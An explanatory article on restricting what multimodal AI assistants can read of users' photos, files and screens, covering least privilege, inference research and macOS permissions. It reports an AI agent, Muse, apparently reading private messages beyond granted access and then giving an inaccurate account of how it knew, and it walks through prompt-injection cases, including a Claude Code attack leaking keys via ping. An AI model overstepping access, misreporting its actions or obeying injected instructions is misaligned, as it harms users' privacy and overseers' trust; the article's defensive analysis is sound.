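# Limiting what a multimodal AI assistant can see of a user's files, caches, photos and screen

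## What an assistant can reach on a device, and what least privilege asks

A multimodal AI assistant is an AI model that accepts images as well as text, together with the software that feeds it data and carries out its requests. People use them on phones and personal computers to find documents, describe photographs, fill in forms and operate other programs. Each of these jobs needs some of the user's data, but on many devices the assistant can reach far more, including years of photographs, folders of scanned letters, copies left behind by other programs, and whatever is on the screen. Computer scientists have worried about programs with too much access since at least the 1970s, and the rule they developed then, least privilege, is still the usual starting point.

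For example, a user with 12,000 photos might ask an assistant to find last week's shop receipt and enter it on an expense form. The task needs only one photo, but choices made by the operating system's maker, the assistant's developer and the user together determine how many photos the assistant can read and how many are sent to someone else's computer.

### The model and the software around it

The model is a trained network that takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a file by itself. The assistant software around it, which engineers often call the harness, determines what tools the model has and what those tools can read. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report on agents that work in text, recommends evaluating a model and its harness together, because the quality of the harness can make a strong model do badly or a modest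 one do well.

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the process. The developer supplies a list of tools with a description of each. When a tool would help, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The software runs the operation, puts the result into the next message to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model produces a final answer. The model "never runs anything on its own", and it receives only a tool's description and result. In the receipt task, the model might request a search of last week's photos for the word "total". The software then returns one image, forty thumbnails, or the whole camera roll, depending on how its developer wrote the search tool.

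Where a model runs does not determine how much of a user's data it can read. A model on the user's own laptop can read all the user's files if the software gives it a command line under the user's account. A model in a distant data centre receives only a single cropped picture if that is all the software sends. Running a model locally does not guarantee that the data stays on the device either, because the model may have a tool that reaches the internet.

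### Why a program can usually read what its user can

On macOS and other systems in the Unix tradition, a program runs with the privileges of the person who starts it. The system checks a file's permissions against the user's identity, without considering the program's purpose. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* explains that this suits a mail client, which has to read the user's mail, but gives a photo editor from an unknown developer the same access. Apple once illustrated the problem to developers with an imaginary app for watching grass grow. Anyone who exploited a flaw in it could read the user's email, steal files and collect the full browsing history, though the app needed none of them.

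Operating systems have since added checks that depend on which program requests access. macOS now asks for the user's consent before an app can search the Documents folder, open the photo library or record the screen. Microsoft has gone further for assistants on Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an experimental preview in which the Copilot Actions feature runs under a separate agent account instead of the logged-on user's. The agent still gets access in large pieces. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six folders that an agent may request, including Pictures, and a user who chooses "Allow Always" opens all six. If the 12,000 photos are in Pictures, an agent that needs only the receipt also gets access to the other 11,999.

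Vendors are also seeking broader access for their assistants. According to ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access to users' Macs*, Google is preparing an option that would let Gemini read, change or delete files anywhere on a Mac, including other people's files, without asking each time. Google had not switched the option on when ITPro reported it.

### Least privilege and excess access

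The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's eight design principles are still standard teaching, and Levchenko (2017) showed students the original page in *CSE 127*, a university security course. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong, and that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

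Two other principles on the same page matter almost as much here. Fail-safe defaults means that a system should deny access by default and list what it permits, rather than allow access by default and list what it forbids. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate and prompt a complaint, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access and relies on remembered results of earlier checks only with caution. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying the 1975 principles to assistants built on language models, and concludes that a program that needs an extra right for one action should give it up as soon as the action is over.

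Excess access is whatever the assistant can read beyond what the task needs. In the receipt example, an assistant that can read the whole library has excess access to 11,999 photos. Once it has filled in the form it needs none, so if the permission stays in force, the excess is 12,000. This count is crude, since one photo of a passport may matter more than a thousand photos of sunsets. Mickens (2026) also points out in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* that a photo permission gives access to whatever a model can infer from the pictures. But the count does show excess that the user cannot see from the result, because the expense form looks the same whether the assistant could read one photo or all of them.

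Restricting an app's access can stop it from doing its job. An image editor that couldn't open images would be useless, and The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) describes how a sandboxed app collects one exception after another until it can work. This problem affects assistants more than most programs. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* observes that assistants become more useful as they draw on more data and apps, which gives developers a reason to ask for loose permissions and to ask only once. It is also impossible to fix the right set of privileges in advance, because an assistant's job changes with each request.

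### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Even an honest program can misuse its access. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* is the standard account of how this happens. It tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let it replace the billing records with debugging output.

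Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them impractical. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Nor could it carry a list of sensitive file names, unless somebody revised the compiler whenever a new file appeared. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and proves the right to use it. Users give the compiler a ticket instead of a file name, so someone without a ticket for the billing file can't make the compiler write to it. The ordinary "Open" window can work in much the same way, when an app receives only the file that the user clicks.

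An assistant is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It has the user's access, and it takes in material that other people created. In a prompt injection attack, text or images that a model reads as data act on it as instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker never interacts with the assistant but plants the content in something it will later read, such as a web page, a document or a picture.

How far this can be fixed is in dispute. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is the more pessimistic. It argues that a language model has no internal division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, a small piece of text. Developers can close a classic confused-deputy hole, but it calls language models "inherently confusable". It therefore advises developers to focus on ordinary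 software limits on what the whole system can do, and not to use a model at all where they cannot accept the remaining risk. Others are still trying to train models to resist prompt injection, and newer models do seem to resist it better. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a documentation page for software that runs AI agents, warns against giving tools to older or smaller models, and advises anyone who must do so to keep to read-only tools and minimal file access. That advice is especially relevant to private local setups, because models that fit on a laptop are usually small.

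Least privilege is useful here because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Suppose one of the 12,000 photos shows a flyer with small print telling an AI assistant to attach the user's identity documents to its next form. If the software has opened the whole library, the model could read the flyer and find the documents, whereas if it has opened only the receipt, the model never sees the flyer and has no identity documents to attach.

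### The routes by which pictures arrive

Local images reach an assistant by at least five routes, and closing one leaves the others open. For example, a tool can open a file by its path, the file's address on the disk. It can query the photo library, which macOS protects separately from folders such as Documents and Downloads. It can also find derived copies, data that programs make from an original, such as thumbnails, temporary files, extracted text and search indexes. Microsoft's Recall feature, which takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds so that users can search what they have seen, creates many such copies. Privacy International describes a security analysis of the first version, which found that material stayed in Recall's database after the user had deleted it from the mail or messaging app it came from. Microsoft has since made the feature optional and encrypted the database.

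Other people's pictures arrive through chats, email and shared albums, and the user doesn't control what is in them. It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri From Reading Your Chats* reports a complaint from Signal, the encrypted messaging service, that assistants on recent phones can also read whatever is on the screen. Signal adds that because a chat appears on every participant's screen, one person's assistant may expose the whole group.

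The shop receipt could easily be reachable by all five routes at once: as an exported file, as an entry in the photo library, as a thumbnail, in a chat with the colleague who paid half, and in a window the user left open. An assistant denied access to the photo library might still see the receipt, or anything else in the library, by another route.

### Reading on the device and sending off it

One boundary limits what the assistant software may read on the device, and a second limits what leaves the device for a remote model. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls enforcing the second kind of limit "confinement". A borrowed program may use the data, but the system ensures that the program cannot release it. Suppose that 80 of the user's 12,000 photos date from last week. Some plausible designs for the receipt task then compare as follows.

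| Design | Photos the software can read | Photos that leave the device |
|---|---|---|
| Whole library open, every photo uploaded for searching | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Whole library open, search on the device, one result sent | 12,000 | 1 |
| Whole library open, local model, no network access | 12,000 | 0 |
| Last week's photos open, all of them sent | 80 | 80 |
| User picks the receipt by hand | 1 | 1 |

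The last design gives the assistant no excess access, but the user has to find the relevant items, which was half of the assistant's purpose.

Companies tend to make promises about what data leaves the device. Apple states that a model on the device first judges whether it can handle a request and, if it cannot, the device sends "only data relevant to your request" to Apple's servers. Apple's software decides what is relevant, and the user can check afterwards by exporting Apple's log of the requests sent. None of this limits what the software reads on the device, and Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, notes that the upgraded Siri needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. Companies can also change what leaves the device and where it goes. Some of Apple's newer AI features run on Google's servers, and 9to5Mac's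 *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* describes the prompt that now asks the user's permission. Privacy International reports that Amazon removed the option that had let owners of its Echo speakers stop the devices from sending data to the company.

The wider the inner boundary, the more security depends on the outer one, which may have gaps its builders did not foresee. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which the attacker hid instructions in a code file. The assistant followed them, reading secret keys from a settings file and then running "ping", a harmless-looking command that tests whether another computer responds. The address it looked up contained the keys, so the lookup carried them to the attacker's server.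 The software required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping". The paper analyzes eleven attacks and finds a breach of least privilege in six. In all eleven it finds a failure of secure information flow, the rule that governs where data may travel and whose input may steer a program. The cases illustrate kinds of attack, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common each kind is. They do suggest that cutting excess access would have helped against about half of these attacks, and that the others call for controls on where data and instructions can go.

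## What a model can infer from ordinary photos and files

A vision model can get many facts from a single photo. It can transcribe any legible text, such as the policy number on an insurance card. It can often work out where the photographer stood from signs and buildings, even when the file contains no coordinates. It can also combine photos, so a school badge in one and a street corner in another may together show where a child spends the day.

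Companies have long drawn conclusions about people from structured text such as browsing records, purchases and postcodes. Radway, Mickens and colleagues argue that recent models can do the same with photos, inboxes and calendars, which a phone already stores in one place.

### What a photo permission covers

When an Android app first asks for access to the user's photos, the system's window names the resource but doesn't have to include a reason. Apple requires the developer to write a reason, which usually describes the benefit to the user. Neither window describes what the software could infer from the photos. Apple and Google can't check this, because the analysis may happen on the developer's own servers. A user who taps "Allow" therefore gives the recipient whatever its models can infer from the photos, including what better models can infer later if the recipient keeps copies.

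A stranger looking through the album could draw many of the same conclusions. The main difference is cost, because few companies could pay people to study millions of albums, whereas a model needs a few minutes for each.

Facts that are harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photo showing a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of the three identifies the patient alone, but together they may narrow the possibilities to a few people. They also cite an older result that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

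They then tested whether models recognise this kind of risk, using 6,736 images labelled for 22 attributes. Leading models sorted images into broad levels of severity fairly well when given the scheme, but underestimated the risk that came from combinations. An assistant that asks a model to screen out sensitive photos one at a time would probably make the same mistake. The scheme also underrates combinations, because it rates a photo with one strong identifier above a photo with any number of weak clues. Weak clues are also hard to label. Human annotators agreed on 80% of answers for photos whose most serious content was weak clues, compared with 94.5% for photos with sensitive details such as medical information.

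### Priva-See: what 465 people's phones revealed

Mickens and colleagues built an app, Priva-See, to imitate what an advertising company might do with ordinary phone permissions. They recruited 465 adults in the United States through a paid research platform, half with iPhones and half with Android phones. The app asked for contacts, current location, photos, calendar events and, on iPhones, reminders. Participants had to grant access to some of each, including at least 10 photos and 30 contacts.

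The app then uploaded up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries, but only 10 photos, which it chose for being revealing. It preferred screenshots, favourites and photos in folders with words like "private" or "secret" in their names. It also favoured photos with embedded coordinates, treating the most common place as the user's home and the most distant places as holidays or other notable events. If a chosen photo looked like a receipt or an identity document, the app sharpened it so that the model could read the text.

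Two freely available Llama models did the analysis, one for text and one for images. A further step picked the five conclusions most likely to be sensitive, specific and correct, and the app showed them to the participant in under three minutes on average. Participants rated 48.8% of these conclusions as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate.

About a quarter of the conclusions concerned location, 17.4% money, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.6% mental health. Some were vague enough to fit many people, such as a guess that the user was a suburban homeowner on a moderate to high income. But from photos alone, the system also read a car insurance policy number, recognised an identity card from a residential corrections facility and identified a screenshot showing the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Nearly a quarter of the conclusions referred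 to "you or someone close to you", so one person granting access also exposed relatives and friends who had not agreed to it.

Wrong inferences matter too, because a company may act on them. From photos of someone standing beside a horse, the model inferred that the user had a personal connection to the animal, possibly as its owner or a frequent rider. The person was the user's daughter. Wrong assumptions about income accounted for a third of the inaccuracies that participants described.

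It is harder to say how much of this came from the photos. They featured in only 15.1% of the explanations the model gave for its conclusions, the lowest share of the four kinds of data, while location featured in 36.3%. This is unsurprising, since there were 10 photos and thousands of contacts. The figure also relies on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match what influenced its conclusions. The accuracy figures are participants' own judgements. Mickens and colleagues consider them a lower bound because a large company would have better models and far more data, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

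Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company each kind of access. Comfort fell for every kind of access, and most for the camera roll. In the fitted model, for a participant with average ratings of the conclusions, the odds of choosing a higher comfort level dropped by about two-thirds for the camera roll, about half for calendar and location, and 40% for contacts, where comfort had been low from the start. At the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they had become more comfortable.

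These are stated intentions, collected minutes after an unsettling demonstration, and the study had no comparison group. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. Participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate conclusions but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, so accuracy by itself did not seem to be what upset them. Those who disliked an accurate conclusion mostly said its subject was private.

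The researchers recommend that permission windows describe the likely consequences of sharing, for example that an app with location access can work out where the user lives and works. They also want phones to record which photos an app opened, since Apple's privacy report logs only that the app used the photo library. The study gives some support to the first proposal, but its participants saw five conclusions about their own lives, and a general sentence in a permission window might have much less effect.

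### HolmesEye: how much ten photos give away

*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner test of photos than Priva-See, which mixed them with other data. Its dataset, PAPI, covers 251 volunteers in 31 occupations, each of whom supplied 10 photos and reported 12 facts about themselves. The facts ranged from plain ones such as age, sex, region and occupation to more abstract ones such as income level, daily routines, health, leadership tendency and Myers-Briggs personality type.

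Their system, HolmesEye, works in five steps:

1. A vision model describes each photo separately.
2. It compares the photos in groups of three, looking for connections.
3. A language model sorts these notes into a draft profile and lists what is missing.
4. The vision model looks at all the photos again to answer questions about the gaps.
5. The language model settles the final profile.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, HolmesEye averaged 90.5%. The same model scored 79.7% when it received the photos with one carefully tuned prompt. Removing the step that compares photos lowered the score for occupation from 94.3% to 79.6% but barely changed the score for region. This is direct evidence that some facts become clear only across several pictures.

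Fifty educated human judges, who could use search engines, averaged 75.5% on the same kind of task. They took about eleven and a half minutes to profile each person, while HolmesEye took less than three and a half. The gap in scores was widest for social attributes such as income and occupation, where the judges averaged 69.3% and HolmesEye 92.3%. However, the judges saw only 50 of the 251 people, while HolmesEye's figures in the comparison are averages for all 251, so the scores do not cover the same set of people.

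Liu and colleagues also varied the number of photos per person, using the single tuned prompt rather than HolmesEye. Three of the models scored as follows.

| Photos per person | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 51.2% | 58.7% |
| 7 | 72.5% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| 9 | 76.2% | 72.3% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 79.7% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 80.1% | 76.2% | 79.1% |

Going from five photos to ten raised Claude's score by 17.5 points, and an eleventh photo raised it by 0.4. Taken at face value, this means a cap on shared photos protects against profiling only if it is very low. Cutting an assistant's access from 12,000 photos to 500 would still leave it with fifty times the ten photos these models needed.

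The table has a row for eleven photos, but PAPI holds only ten per person, and the paper does not explain where the eleventh came from. The ten-photo row also matches the scores for all 251 people to the decimal, although Liu and colleagues describe this as a test on 50 people, so the rows may come from different samples. The steep rise up to ten photos is therefore better supported than the levelling off afterwards, which depends on the eleven-photo row alone.

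The percentages also aren't shares of correct answers, because near misses earned partial credit on most attributes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers on age, region, occupation and personality type, including its own. There is no score for guessing without photos, so some of the 62.2% at five photos may reflect what a sensible guess would earn.

The choice of photos probably matters most. Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to choose pictures that hinted at their attributes without showing them outright, and some volunteers substituted similar public images. Ten random pictures from a camera roll, including several near-identical shots of the same dinner, would presumably reveal less, and a model might need many more of them to build the same profile. But software that can read a whole library does not have to pick at random. Priva-See, for example, prioritizes screenshots and "secret"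 folders. The models tested are also old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Photos can expose specific secrets as well as a general profile of the user. Suppose that 12 of the user's 12,000 photos show a passport, a password or something equally damaging. A random sample of 10 photos would include at least one of them about 1% of the time, a sample of 80 about 8%, and a sample of 1,000 about 65%. So even if a model's general picture of the user stops improving after a few dozen photos, each additional photo still adds to the chance of exposing a particular secret. A cap in the hundreds does little against profiling but reduces this second risk. It does so only if it limits what the software can read, because software that searches every photo and uploads ten can choose the ten most damaging.

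### Places and videos

Phones and apps can strip the coordinates from a photo before sharing it, but the scene stays visible. According to *Not Where You Think* (2026), most established defences for location privacy blur or generalise coordinates and routes, which does not stop a model from recognising a place from the picture. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to compare several analyses, to trust concrete evidence such as landmarks, road signs, architecture and vegetation over speculation, and to commit to a single location, with coordinates if possible.

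*Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China, nine of whom said that a model had directly identified a location. One was "dumbfounded" when a model named the street from a photo of a pigeon. Another found that a model got the province right but the city wrong. These are recollections, and the interviewers did not check whether the original files contained coordinates that the software might have read. They do show that people who upload a picture for one purpose may not expect a model to identify the location.

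Evidence on video is mixed. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people had already published, and asked models and 60 human judges to infer seven facts about the person who made each one. They describe the models as superhuman, but the model with the best score for occupation answered "unknown" 96.5% of the time. It was right in 76.9% of the cases where it gave an answer, which is about 3% of all cases. The human judges always gave an answer and were right 29.9% of the time.

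Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max allows a fairer comparison with the judges because it answered more often. Working from the full videos, it gave an occupation about three-quarters of the time and was right in 35.1% of those cases, which was better than the judges. It also beat them on gender, marital status and place of residence, though it declined to answer on marital status nearly two-thirds of the time. On residence, which had to be correct down to the district or county, it scored 37.3% against their 31.1%. It did worse than the judges on age, education and income. An assistant with access to a folder of home videos could therefore learn a lot about some people and very little about others, and users can't easily tell which group they are in.

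The models' reasons were sometimes little more than stereotypes. One model took slow camera movement over stone railings and water as a sign that the person filming was a woman, and the absence of companions as a sign that she was single. When the researchers hid the objects a model had named as important, its answers often changed less than its explanation implied. This is also a reason not to put much weight on the finding that 15.1% of explanations in Priva-See cited photos.

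Covering the sensitive part of a picture does not reliably stop inference, since the clue may lie elsewhere in the scene. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, tested three older open models on 522 photos. With private regions masked or replaced, the models still answered 61–70% of questions about private attributes, compared with 77–94% for the unaltered photos. The share of harmless questions they answered also fell, by 12 to 15 percentage points. These rates count all answers, right or wrong. The researchers got better results by adding faint noise computed to make each model refuse private questions, but computing it required access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

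### Apps that searched galleries for wallet phrases

Criminals have exploited photo access with much simpler tools. Many people who own cryptocurrency keep a screenshot of their recovery phrase, a list of 12 or 24 words that restores a wallet on any device. Anyone who reads the words can take the money, and the owner cannot change the phrase. In *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play*, the security company Kaspersky describes malicious code it found in 10 apps on Google Play and 11 on Apple's App Store. According to Paganini's *SparkCat campaign target crypto wallets* (2025), the code was discovered in late 2024, but the attacks had been running since at least March of that year.

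Some of the apps containing SparkCat were bait, including messengers that advertised AI features, while others were working products, such as the food delivery app ComeCome. ComeCome asked for access to the user's photos when they opened a customer support chat, where people often want to send a picture. Once it had permission, SparkCat went through every photo it could reach. It downloaded a text recognition model for the phone's language, compared the text in each picture with a list of keywords and patterns from the attackers' server, and uploaded the pictures that matched. The attackers could have searched for bank documents or passwords by changing the list.

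The Google Play apps had more than 242,000 downloads in total. Some of those downloads may not have led to theft, since SparkCat could steal nothing from people who refused it access or kept no such screenshot. The figure also excludes downloads from the App Store and from unofficial sites that carried the same code. Apple and Google removed the apps, but Kaspersky (2026) reported in April that a new variant had passed both stores' checks, in two apps on the App Store and one on Google Play. The iPhone version looked for English phrases, which widened its reach beyond Asia. Crypto Valley Journal's *SparkKitty malware steals photos containing crypto seed phrases* notes that reliable installation figures exist only for the earlier wave.

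The same article says that most versions of a related program, SparkKitty, skip the search and upload the entire gallery for the attackers to sort through later. According to The Block's *SparkKitty malware hidden in mobile apps scans photos* (2026), one Android app containing it had more than 10,000 downloads before it was removed. The problem persisted in late November 2026. Cybernews' *Wukong app flagged for stealing crypto screenshots* reports that Apple had flagged a food delivery app for containing SparkCat, and that a new version had since appeared in the store under a different publisher, with no statement that the malicious code was gone.

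SparkCat needed only text recognition and a word list. An assistant with a general vision model can search for anything that someone can describe, and an attacker who gets instructions into its input may be able to direct that search, even when the assistant's developer is honest. Kaspersky advises keeping secrets out of the gallery and granting access only to specific photos. Restricting access this way limits the damage even when the user trusts the wrong app. SparkCat could read only what the user had granted, so someone who had shared one picture of a spoiled dinner with ComeCome's support chat would have given the attackers only that picture.

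## Folder permissions and sandboxes in the operating system

Personal computers give programs more freedom than phones do, though Apple and Microsoft have added narrower checks over the years. These checks run in the operating system, outside the assistant, so they still apply when an attacker's text has steered the model or the assistant's developer has made a mistake. Their main weakness is that a user can grant access to a great deal by approving a single request.

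### How a Mac decides whether an assistant may open a file

Suppose that the user has exported the shop receipt to the Documents folder on a Mac, and an assistant tries to open it there. People tend to call every control along the way "permissions", but the Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* distinguishes several, which work roughly in this order:

1. macOS looks at the file's own permissions, which record who may read or change it and apply to every program equally. The assistant runs with the user's privileges and the user owns the receipt, so the request passes. If it failed here, no other setting could let it through.
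2. If the assistant's app runs in a sandbox, macOS compares the request with the app's entitlements, a list of abilities that the developer has sealed into the app's signature. The user can't change this list.
3. Documents is one of the places that macOS treats as private, so its privacy system, called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), looks for an earlier decision about this app. If there is none, a window asks the user.
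4. If the user agrees, the assistant software reads the file and can pass the picture to the model.

The user's answer in step 3 covers the whole folder, so an assistant allowed to open the receipt can also open the tax returns beside it. *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) describes the matching switches in System Settings, which turn each app's access to Desktop, Documents or Downloads on or off. To share a single file, the user can instead choose it in the system's Open window. This counts as consent and gives the app that file without the rest of the folder.

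Step 2 has no effect on an assistant whose developer has not adopted a sandbox. The Mac developer Reece (2026) notes in *Muse privacy and trust* that Muse, the personal AI agent Meta launched in September 2026, runs outside a sandbox.

The privacy check in step 3 also has gaps. The Eclectic Light Company's list of protected places in macOS 26 includes Desktop, Documents, Downloads, cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups. It does not include the Pictures folder or folders that users create in their home folder, such as "Scans". macOS protects the photo library separately, but an unsandboxed assistant can probably open images stored outside the library in those folders without a permission prompt.

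TCC also determines which app is responsible for a request by tracing back through the chain of programs that led to it. A command run in Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, uses Terminal's privacy settings, and a helper program usually uses those of its parent app. This matters for coding assistants, which people often start from Terminal. If a user once gave Terminal broad access to fix a backup script, an assistant started there has the same access, and the settings show only Terminal's name. wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* describes a flaw that let a permission prompt name one app while the user's answer applied to another. Apple fixed the flaw in macOS 15.5 but not in the two older versions.

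### Data that belongs to other apps

Many of a user's pictures, such as chat attachments, are in folders that other apps manage. A sandboxed Mac app keeps its data in a private folder called a container, and apps from the same developer can share a group container. Since macOS 15, the system has shown a prompt when an app from a different developer tries to read one of these folders.

macOS 27 removed the prompt. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* quotes Apple's release note, according to which such an attempt "no longer prompts the user for authorization". macOS refuses it by default, and a user who wants to allow it has to find the entry in the Privacy & Security settings. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default in practice. It also removes a moment at which a tired user might have clicked "Allow".

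The drawback is that a refusal can go unnoticed. When a Mac program looks up a group container in the standard way, it gets a plausible address even if it has no right to use the container. The refusal comes later, when the program tries to read a file, and can look like a missing file. Backup programs may skip other apps' data without a warning. If an assistant's search tool treats the refusal as an empty result, the model could tell the user that no such photo exists. The article advises developers to try the read, handle the error and tell the user which setting is responsible, or to let the user pick the file.

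Apple also extended container-style protection to some apps that have no sandbox. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* (Golden Gate is Apple's name for macOS 27) quotes a post whose writer found that Terminal could suddenly no longer open Firefox's profile folder, although it could open a password manager's folder beside it. The writer traced the difference to a list of selected apps in macOS. A user therefore can't assume that macOS protects an app's data just because the data is sensitive. One commenter complained that Firefox's folder contains files that people are supposed to edit by hand, and asked for a way to opt out.

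The same update moved the database where TCC records the user's decisions. A program with Full Disk Access, the widest permission a Mac user can give an app, can no longer rewrite the privacy settings.

### Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access lets an app read protected folders and other apps' data without separate prompts. According to Shivam, this includes Mail, Messages, Safari, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings. An app can't grant itself this access, because the user has to switch it on in System Settings.

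Full Disk Access does not override a file's own permissions, so it does not by itself open another user's private files on the same Mac. It may not override every newer protection either. In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, a post on Apple's support forum, a user reports that Terminal could no longer read files in Documents after another app edited them, even though Terminal had Full Disk Access. The user asked whether Apple intended this, and a single report can't settle that.

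Folder permissions do little to protect photos once a user grants an assistant Full Disk Access. Granting it so the assistant can find a receipt in a message thread also gives the assistant access to the rest of the Mac's messages, mail and pictures. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that desktop agents such as OpenClaw, OpenAI's Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant it. The Eclectic Light Company says that when an app has trouble reaching a protected folder, adding it to the Full Disk Access list is usually the simplest first step. It also advises checking the list periodically because many apps end up with access they don't need.

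Apple says Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, calls that "nonsense" and names some of the apps that have the permission on one MacBook Pro, including a file manager, an RSS reader, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and a Madden football game. Voorhees agrees with Apple about the danger from agents but worries that rules written for agents could break utilities that Mac users depend on.

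### The dispute over Muse and Apple Messages

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, on Meta's servers. A separate system called Sentinel checks each action Muse proposes, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service.

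Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, installed Muse on an iPhone and a Mac. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, Muse sent him a notification on September 19 proposing an article based on a private conversation in Apple's Messages app. Muse also mentioned an editor's message about a Monday deadline. In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, Aten says "I never gave it permission to read my messages" and remembers explicitly choosing to withhold them.

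When Aten asked Muse how it knew, Muse replied that it had seen notifications, the short previews that appear when a message arrives. Aten then found that Muse had synchronised the Mac's Messages database up to row 187,462. Aten did not know how many messages that represented, but a few previews would not explain a row number that high.

Meta replied on September 30. According to NDTV Profit, the company says Muse can't read message content unless the user has turned on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse. Meta executive David Singleton added that even a bug in the app could not get around these protections, and that what Muse said about notifications was inaccurate. Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse was not in the list of apps requesting it.

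Reece tested Meta's technical claim by adding code to another unsandboxed Mac app to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. When Reece tried to have the app control Terminal and read the database through it, macOS displayed a further prompt, which Aten would presumably have noticed. These tests support Meta's account of how macOS normally behaves, but they can't show what was switched on, or when, on Aten's machine. Centrum.cz lists a forgotten permission, a fault in the interface, a misreading of the database and a real bug as possible explanations, and no independent examination has established which is correct.

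The two settings in Meta's defence do not offer equal protection. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, but the Messages connector is a switch inside Meta's own software. If someone turns on Full Disk Access so that Muse can tidy a folder, only Meta's switch still protects their messages.

A separate computer would not necessarily have helped. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* says that Aten kept a Mac mini just for testing new agents. Other people also buy dedicated machines for this, but such a machine holds its owner's private data once they sign in and let messages and photos sync to it.

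### Apple's changes in October and November 2026

On October 2, Apple announced that it would add controls so that users could grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action". It wrote that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, and that this also affected the people those users were writing to. Apple did not name Meta or Muse.

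The first beta of macOS 27.3 followed on November 3. When macOS blocks an app from reading a protected file, it records the attempt, and the app can then appear in the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. The developer then only has to send the user to that screen and ask for one click. International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* reports that a code researcher known as pdfu found an inactive setting that would keep blocked apps off the list. The researcher also found an unfinished feature called Private Folders, which might let users open protected folders one at a time. It was unclear whether that would ever include the folder with the Messages database.

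Apple's new controls arrived in the second beta in mid-November. Full Disk Access still exists, but Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* describes a new approval screen with a warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app. The user has to review a list of what the app will be able to do, including "View Hidden and Recently Deleted Photos", which the old switch did not mention. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* adds that the screen encourages users to grant access to specific folders instead.

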